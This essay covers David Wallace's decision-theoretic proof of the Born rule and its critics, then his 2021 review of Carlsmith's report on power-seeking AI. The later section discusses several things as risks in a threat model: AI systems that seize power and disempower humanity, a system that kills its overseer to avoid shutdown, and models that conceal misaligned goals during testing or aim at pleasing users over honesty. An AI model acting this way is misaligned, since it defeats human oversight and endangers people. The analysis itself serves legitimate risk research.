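Wallace defends branching indifference on practical grounds. Branching happens constantly and nobody can control it, so nobody could act on a preference about it. State supervenience seems harder to deny, since an agent who violates it values the same outcome differently under two descriptions.

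Diachronic consistency needs more argument, because people do violate it. For example, a drinker may ask a friend to stop him ordering another glass after his second. Wallace answers that we don't regard such cases as rational, and that we cope with them because they are exceptions. In a branching universe people split trillions of times a second, by any reasonable count, and an agent whose later selves disagreed with them at every split could not plan anything.

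He illustrates this with a rule that David Albert invented as a counterexample, under which a person cares about each branch in proportion to its weight multiplied by his body mass there, because there is more of him in the branches where he is heavier. Someone who follows this rule doesn't mind whether he diets. But he wants his later selves to get fat in the branches where he wins and thin in those where he loses, and he has a reason to hire minders to make them do it.

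### Why not count branches?

The obvious rival to the Born rule gives every branch the same probability. In the example above, this rival gives "up" a probability of 1/2. The later self in each branch cannot detect that branch's weight, so it is natural to ask why weight should matter.

Wallace first replies that there is no correct number of branches to count. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that there is one. Suppose an agent bets on a two-way measurement and receives a prize of utility r if the result is "up". If every branch counts equally, the bet is worth r/2. If she makes another two-way measurement after winning, with nothing at stake, there are three branches, two of them with the prize, and the bet is worth 2r/3. Once she has won, she doesn't care whether she makes the extra measurement, but beforehand she would pay to ensure that she does.

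The first reply rules out literal counting but not subtler rules, such as averaging the count over a range of reasonable descriptions. The second is stronger because it applies to any rule under which further splitting makes a result more important, so the case against branch counting depends mainly on diachronic consistency. Everett had argued that squared amplitude is the only measure on branches that further branching leaves unchanged, and Bacciagaluppi and Ismael point out that his derivation is close to the modern proof.

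Counting also conflicts with experiment. After 100 measurements like the one above, most possible sequences contain about 50 "ups", but physicists find about 67. A critic who thinks counting is the only natural rule will take this conflict as evidence against many worlds, so the conflict alone does not help Wallace.

### Are the axioms really requirements of reason?

The philosopher Huw Price agrees that probability has to be understood through its links with decision, but in his talk *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2007) he doubts that branching provides anything suitably like a decision under uncertainty. When you win an ordinary gamble, the loser is only someone you might have been, whereas in a branching universe somebody really does lose. In the paper of the same name, Price (2008) suggests that an agent might treat later selves as a just ruler treats subjects, refusing to let one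 suffer for the benefit of the rest.

Wallace replies that such an agent can express most of this concern by giving bad outcomes a very low utility. The agent breaks an axiom only by refusing to accept suffering no matter how small its weight. That axiom is continuity, which the proof could largely do without.

This works if the concern is how bad each life is, but less well if it is the pattern across lives. Adam Elga suggested the case of a student who prefers physics to history but would most like one later self to study each. Wallace asks what would stop the later self who studies history from switching to physics. If she would switch, the student is in conflict with a later self. If she wouldn't, "history after a split" is a separate reward with its own utility. The second answer saves the theorem, but Wallace admits that it cannot be used routinely. If the value of every reward depended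 on how it arose, no two bets would offer the same reward and decision theory could not be applied.

Maudlin's objection is more sweeping. Many-worlds quantum mechanics is deterministic, and he holds that decision theory for a deterministic world needs only the axiom that preferences be transitive, so any consistent ranking of acts should be rational. Wallace answers that agents in a deterministic world also have to carry out plans over time, and cannot value the same outcome differently under different names. This is a good answer, but it makes the theorem depend on a view of what an agent is as well as on quantum mechanics.

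André Mandolesi, a mathematician at the Federal University of Bahia, has examined the proof in the most detail. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2017, first posted in 2015), Mandolesi found it mostly correct, with gaps that looked repairable. For example, the proof needs an extra axiom that the agent prefers at least one act to another, because an agent who is indifferent to everything satisfies the conclusion trivially. Mandolesi also found that the proof does not need macrostate indifference.

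In the second part, Mandolesi (2018) argues that most of the axioms are not requirements of reason at all. One of his examples has two bets on equal weights:

- Bet B pays 1,000 dollars on "up" and nothing on "down".
- Bet C is the same, but the losers then play a further equal bet in which they gain 1,000 dollars or pay 100.

An agent who would accept the further bet on its own must, by diachronic consistency, prefer C to B. But both bets produce some branches with 1,000 dollars, and C adds branches with a loss. To prefer C, the agent must believe that the winning branches count for more in C than in B. Mandolesi sees no reason to believe this before the Born rule is established. Wallace could reply that the loser in B would want the further bet, so an agent who forbids it is in conflict with a later self. This reply works only if the loser should ignore the winners who already exist in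 other branches, which is very close to what Price disputes.

Mandolesi also finds a tension between erasure and decoherence. Branches stay separate because records remain in their surroundings, while erasure requires the agent to remove every trace, including any in light that has already left the laboratory. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since the axiom allows a different act for each starting state, but no real person could perform such acts. Wallace, though, needs only the preferences an agent would have if such acts were available, and decision theory often relies on hypothetical choices.

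Small errors in preparing a state raise a further problem. Suppose an electron is prepared with spin "up", and a bet pays 1,000 dollars on "up" and loses a million on "down". No preparation is perfect, so some "down" branches of minute weight will exist. The agent can't justify ignoring them until the Born rule has been proved, and the same is true of the leftover interference in decoherence. The problem most directly threatens the continuity axiom, which the main steps of the proof don't use. But if real erasures produce only nearly identical states, it also threatens state supervenience.

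Several recent papers look for another route:

- *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds hidden assumptions in Deutsch's original derivation, including one that the value of a result does not depend on what else is measured with it. Wallace had already identified a closely related gap in 2003, and his later proof fills it by means of state supervenience.
- *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) doubts that Deutsch's principles are as straightforward as he thought, and offers a derivation from different ones that is meant to suit many interpretations. If it succeeds, it weakens Wallace's claim that such a proof needs many worlds.
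- *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) drops rational choice altogether and asks which weights remain stable when one describes the records of results more finely. That avoids the quarrel about reason, but it leaves open why anyone should act on the weights.

### Betting on a theory and testing it

Even if the theorem is right, it only establishes how people who already accept many worlds should act. Scientists also need to know whether experiments support the theory, but every possible sequence of results occurs in some branch, so it might seem that no data could count against many worlds. Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, argues that the Oxford version of many worlds undermines itself, because experiments in such a universe could not have confirmed quantum mechanics.

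Wallace accepts that observers in some branches will be misled, but denies that this is unique to quantum theory. Suppose the British government says it has chosen one person in ten million at random for open surveillance, and others accuse it of watching tens of thousands. Anyone who finds herself under surveillance should conclude that the government is probably lying. But if it is telling the truth, five or six people will reason this way and be wrong.

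The Oxford philosopher Eleanor March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, examines a dilemma that critics posed in 2014. In a branch with abnormal statistics, the theorem implies that one should bet by the Born rule, while the evidence supports doing the opposite. In a normal branch, the evidence alone justifies the Born rule, so the theorem is redundant.

James Read defended the theorem against the first charge in 2018. He argued that observers who see abnormal statistics will stop believing the theory, so the theorem will no longer apply to them. But he largely accepted the second charge. In his view, the theorem matters mainly to people who believe in many worlds without any statistical evidence, and there are few such people.

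March thinks the first half of this defence needs repair, because a person who starts out certain of a theory can never lose that certainty by ordinary updating. She reads the theorem instead as a statement about conditional belief: supposing that many worlds is true and the quantum state is a particular one, your confidence in a result should equal its weight. Evidence can then raise or lower your confidence in many worlds in the usual way. For example, if many worlds gives "up" a weight of 2/3, a rival theory gives it a chance of 1/3, and you start with equal confidence in both, then seven "ups" in ten runs favour many worlds by 16 to 1, while three "ups" favour the rival by the same ratio.

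This also answers the charge of redundancy. Without the theorem or something equivalent, the bare theory predicts no probabilities, so the data could neither support nor undermine it. Defenders could add the Born rule as an extra postulate, but Wallace aimed to add nothing to the theory.

Wallace's book also contains a theorem for agents who are unsure whether many worlds is true. With some additional axioms from ordinary decision theory, it shows that they should update their beliefs as March describes. The weak point is the step from how much agents should care about a branch to what they should believe. The original argument gives them a reason to care less about what happens in low-weight branches. Adlam's challenge is to explain why anyone should be confident of not being in one. Critics who reject Wallace's account of belief as a disposition to bet will not think he has met that challenge.

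### What changes in everyday life

If the theorem holds, someone who believes in many worlds will make the same choices between bets as someone who believes in one world governed by chance. This is the main reason Wallace thinks the theory should change almost nothing about how people live. When a reckless driver gets home safely, there may be other branches in which a pedestrian died. The total weight of those branches equals the risk he would have run in a single world, so he has the same reasons not to drive recklessly. Good things also do not become more valuable as branches multiply, because the total weight does not grow.

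The theory does allow someone who learns that the bad outcomes really occur to change their values and give those outcomes more importance. Wallace writes that he does not feel inclined to do so, and accepts that some may call him callous.

He also thinks that everyday talk of uncertainty still makes sense if many-worlds is true. Someone who accepts the theory and is "uncertain whether it will rain" can mean that it rains in some future branches but not all. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael reply that if you say you don't know whether Elm Street bends left or right at the park, when you know that it forks, you mislead the person who asked. They seem right that accepting many-worlds changes what a person believes, even if the same words and bets remain appropriate.

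### Decision theory outside physics

Wallace has also worked on rational choice without branching. In "Justifying Conditionalization" (2006), he and Hilary Greaves asked why people who learn new evidence should follow the standard rule for updating their beliefs, which is to adopt the probabilities they had previously assigned on the supposition that the evidence was true. They treated choosing an updating policy as a decision problem and scored beliefs by their epistemic utility, meaning how good a guide to the truth they are.

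Suppose that you give a probability of 0.3 to "the barometer falls and it rains" and 0.1 to "the barometer falls and it stays dry". The standard rule is to believe in rain to degree 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if the barometer falls. Let the penalty for a belief of strength x be the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. The expected penalty from the cases where the barometer falls is

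0.3(1 − x)² + 0.1x²

and this is smallest at exactly x = 0.75. Greaves and Wallace proved the general result: conditionalisation maximises expected epistemic utility if the scoring method never makes one set of probabilities recommend a different set. The condition matters. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the best policy here would be to become certain of rain.

"Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games" (2010) returns to consistency over time, now in games where one player predicts what another will do. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause and recommends taking both boxes, since the prediction is already made.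 Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they are evidence for and recommends taking only the closed box. Before the prediction, both theories favour becoming someone who takes one box, if you can, so a follower of causal decision theory can foresee a conflict with their later self. Wallace uses simple games of this kind to examine what the demand for consistency over time implies for the dispute between the two theories.

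## The review of Carlsmith's report on AI risk

In 2021 Wallace reviewed a draft report on whether advanced AI might permanently take power away from humanity. Its author, Joe Carlsmith, was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that asked the reviewers for probabilities as well as comments. Wallace put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 2 per cent, and Carlsmith had put it at about 5 per cent. The estimates are fairly close, but the two men disagreed about almost every step in reaching them.

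### Six premises

Carlsmith circulated the draft in April 2021 and later released it as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An existential catastrophe, in this literature, is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems. The questionnaire for reviewers, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, lists the three properties behind the name:

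- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

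The argument then has six premises:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
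5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

The third premise needs the most explanation, since it isn't obvious why a machine would seek power. Carlsmith relies on a version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that a capable planner will tend to seek it whatever its goal is. Ben Garfinkel, another of the reviewers, illustrated the problem with an autonomous weapon, which has to predict which actions will kill people. It is hard to give a weapon this ability without also enabling it to predict that killing its overseer would prevent it from being shut down. So its designers must give it objectives that make it reject that plan.

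Carlsmith sees two main obstacles to doing so. Developers usually train an AI on something they can measure, which only approximates what they want. And training searches for a system that performs well, without guaranteeing that it does so for the reason the developers had in mind. Tests may not reveal the mistake, because a system that understood its situation could avoid arousing suspicion until it was in a position to act.

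### How Wallace came to review it

Open Philanthropy published the first reviews in December 2021, and twelve are now public, two of them anonymous. When a reader remarked on the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers among the reviewers, Carlsmith explained that they had been recruited in several ways. He and his colleagues approached a few people because they expected well-developed disagreement, in either direction. They wanted to know how generally thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. They also told the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, that its members were welcome to contribute. A few more reviewers came through what he called miscellaneous routes.

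Carlsmith did not say which of these led to Wallace. Wallace had ties to the people involved. He had written on symmetry and on updating beliefs with Hilary Greaves, who was the institute's founding director. The 80,000 Hours interview appeared a month before the reviews, and one of his former pupils worked for that organisation. But as a philosopher of physics who had long worked on decision theory, he could have been an obvious choice without these connections.

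In its questionnaire, Open Philanthropy warned reviewers that the claims were imprecise. It still asked for rough subjective probabilities because it considered even a rough number better than a word like "plausible". Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but several of Wallace's answers differ from Carlsmith's by much more.

### Two ways to reach 2 per cent

Each premise's figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the figures can be multiplied together. For example, the figure for premise 3 is the probability that alignment is hard, given that people can build APS systems by 2070 and have strong incentives to do so. An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, reached the same total as Wallace from nearly opposite answers.

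| Premise | Wallace | Carlsmith | Anonymous engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 10% | 65% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 95% | 65% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 6. Catastrophe | N/A | 95% | 70% |
| Overall | 2% | 5% | 2% |

Wallace's five figures give

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.017

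and Carlsmith's six give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Wallace gave no answer on premise 6, but this makes almost no difference to his overall estimate. If he had agreed with Carlsmith about it, the product of his probabilities would have fallen from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

Wallace's overall estimate depends heavily on his figure for premise 1, that APS systems will become feasible by 2070, which was the lowest given by any of the twelve reviewers. Multiplying the probabilities for the remaining premises gives about 17 per cent for Wallace and about 8 per cent for Carlsmith. So if APS systems do become feasible by 2070, Wallace's figures imply roughly twice as much risk as Carlsmith's. If Wallace had accepted Carlsmith's 65 per cent for premise 1 and kept his other figures, his overall estimate would have been about 11 per cent.

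Most of this extra pessimism comes from premises 4 and 5. If people have strong incentives to deploy APS systems and safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones, Wallace's answers give a 71 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses power, while Carlsmith's give 26 per cent. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thought that people would correct misaligned systems fairly easily, with help from competing AIs, better cybersecurity and control over computing power. Wallace apparently had much less faith in correction. He expected people to avoid the problem, or at least not to face it for a long time, but he didn't expect them to cope well if they did face it.

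Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk to above 10 per cent a year later, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument.

Two of the more pessimistic reviewers, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, suspected that dividing the risk into steps makes it look too small, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People may give each step a moderate probability without fully imagining that all the earlier steps have happened, and the product then comes out too low. For example, six steps at 60 per cent each give less than 5 per cent. When Open Philanthropy later paid for reviews by 21 forecasters with strong track records, the survey included an extra question about this problem. The worry applies to Wallace's estimates because his reasons for premise 1 seem closely connected with his reasons for premise 3.

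### Do builders have to understand what they build?

According to Carlsmith's summary of his objections, Wallace expected longer timelines. He also suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to make APS systems at all, and he doubted that people would teach an AI its goals by anything as crude as training data.

The suspicion about goals probably rests on reasoning like this:

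1. An APS system makes plans in pursuit of objectives.
2. To build such a planner, people will have to understand how objectives guide its plans.
3. People who understand this can largely choose the objectives.
4. So by the time anyone can build an APS system, much of the alignment problem will already have been solved.

This would explain Wallace's 30 per cent estimate for alignment difficulty, and it also fits his long timelines. If training on data cannot produce a real planner, someone has to discover a better method first, which could take many decades.

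The second step is the weak one. Natural selection involves no understanding, yet it produced human beings, who plan and pursue goals. A blind search can therefore produce a planner, though Garfinkel was sceptical of how much we can learn about AI from the comparison with evolution. The question is whether engineers would find it easier to copy this kind of search or to work out the design of a planner themselves. In 2021, experience with machine learning already suggested that the search was easier. Programmers could not write down rules for recognising a face or translating a paragraph, so they trained networks to do these things, and then found it difficult to explain how the networks did them.

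Carlsmith made a similar point in reply to Garfinkel, who thought that advanced AI might consist of many separate systems working together, somewhat as thousands of people and many pieces of software together develop a space station. Any misalignment might then come from the way people had arranged the parts, and it would resemble the problems of running an institution. Carlsmith thought this important, but he answered that people who need machine learning for basic mental tasks will also struggle to assemble a complicated planner by hand, since much of the useful thinking will happen inside the parts. He allowed that developers might build the planner from parts that they kept short-sighted or limited. That would be close to what Wallace had in mind, because the people who assembled the planner would know where its goals came from.

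The doubt about training data is more persuasive. It is fair to call this method "crude", because examples rarely determine a goal. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for honest answers, and in every training example the honest answer is also the one the user likes. An assistant that aims at honesty and one that aims at pleasing users will then behave identically throughout training, and will differ only when the user dislikes the honest answer. More varied examples would separate those two goals, but other goals would still fit the examples equally well.

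Wallace took the method's crudeness as a reason to expect that people would use something better, but this doesn't clearly follow. A crude method can also be good enough to sell, and premise 3 is about systems that are attractive enough to deploy despite their faults. Garfinkel wrote that the part of the draft that had changed his mind most was its discussion of why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned. The benefits may be large, and if many groups decide separately, one of them is likely to misjudge the danger or not care about it.

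The anonymous engineer also thought it possible that making AI more capable would require better control over its decisions, which is close to Wallace's view. Yet the engineer gave an 80 per cent probability that alignment would be difficult, and expected people to learn from early accidents instead. So the idea that control and capability go together does not by itself lead to a figure as low as Wallace's.

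Even if Wallace is right, people who understand how to install goals in an AI must still choose which goals to install. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, separate the technical problem of making an AI act on the intended values from the normative problem of choosing those values. Wallace's argument is about the technical problem. A government that had solved it could still build an AI to seize power for the government. Carlsmith's premises exclude that danger because they cover only unintended power-seeking, and another anonymous reviewer objected to separating intended from unintended power-seeking.

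### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

Although his estimate was low, Wallace took the risk seriously enough to sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories gives his chair and university, so this is certainly the same David Wallace. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center verified signatures by email or personal contact.

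Dale and Saad name Wallace among the notable philosophers who signed, along with Greaves, David Chalmers, Peter Railton and Daniel Dennett. Wallace had applied Dennett's criterion for real patterns to branches. Huw Price, a critic of Wallace's account of probability, also signed. So did Carlsmith and at least four of the other reviewers: Kokotajlo, Soares, Ben Levinstein and Neel Nanda. Their estimates of the risk ranged from 9 to more than 77 per cent, so one can infer very little from a signature about how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is.

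Signing the statement does not suggest that Wallace had changed his mind since 2021. A 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive amounts to an expected loss of 160 million lives. While discussing drunk driving and many worlds, he had told Wiblin and Harris that anyone who thinks clearly about unlikely events with terrible consequences should already be very worried about them. The statement also covers more than Carlsmith's argument did, including extinction caused by people misusing AI that has no tendency to seek power.

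### The estimate in late 2026

Wallace's estimate of 10 per cent for premise 1 now looks too low. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and in parts of mathematics and software engineering they outperform nearly all specialists. That covers planning and much of what Carlsmith meant by advanced capability. Carlsmith also told Garfinkel that he had deliberately tied his standard for capability to the world of 2021, so that a system could still qualify after everyone else had improved their defences. An AI can therefore count as an APS system without being able to overpower anyone in 2026.

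Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Two reviewers, Eli Lifland and David Thorstad, had asked Carlsmith to make the idea clearer. Today's models can describe in detail what an AI would gain by controlling money, computers or people, but that does not establish how far this knowledge guides their plans. Garfinkel proposed defining an APS system more simply, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked the thought behind this definition but objected that a system that only answers questions could meet it. He wanted to count only systems that use their plans to pursue objectives.

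Advanced capability is also somewhat debatable. Garfinkel pointed out that large networks of people and machines mostly carry out tasks such as engineering, so fully automating one of these tasks is a much greater achievement than outperforming any single engineer. One could reasonably maintain that no APS system exists yet, but a 90 per cent chance that nobody will be able to build one in the next 44 years is much harder to defend.

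If premise 1 is now close to certain, Wallace's other answers imply a risk of about 17 per cent. But those answers need revising too. He seems to have put alignment difficulty at 30 per cent because he expected people to understand an AI's goals before they could build a powerful planner. Developers have instead made today's agents largely by training them with text, human ratings and rewards for completed tasks, and they still cannot reliably read a model's goals from its inner workings. If that removes much of Wallace's reason for optimism, the 30 per cent should rise. Doubling it to 60 per cent would bring the total risk to about 34 per cent. Wallace has not given that estimate, and he might revise his other answers as well, but it shows how much his original estimate of 2 per cent depended on expectations about AI development that have not held up so far.

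Wallace may still prove partly right. Training does not shape goals reliably, and a model that behaves well in familiar situations may not do so in unfamiliar ones. An agent that misunderstands what its owner wants is also less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to look for a more precise method. If further progress depends on finding one, understanding and capability could still advance together, as Wallace expected. But customers mostly reward good behaviour in ordinary use, where a system with the wrong goals may look the same as one with the right goals.

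Thorstad's scepticism has held up better, because it never relied on slow progress. He gave premise 1 a 75 per cent chance but premise 3 only 0.1 per cent, and his overall estimate was 0.00002 per cent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger version of the instrumental convergence thesis than any of the leading defences establishes. Showing that power would be useful for most goals does not show that an AI would try to take it from the whole of humanity. If Thorstad is right, premise 3 lacks support however soon capable planners arrive. An estimate as low as Wallace's now needs an argument of that kind, because it can no longer rely on capable planners arriving late.
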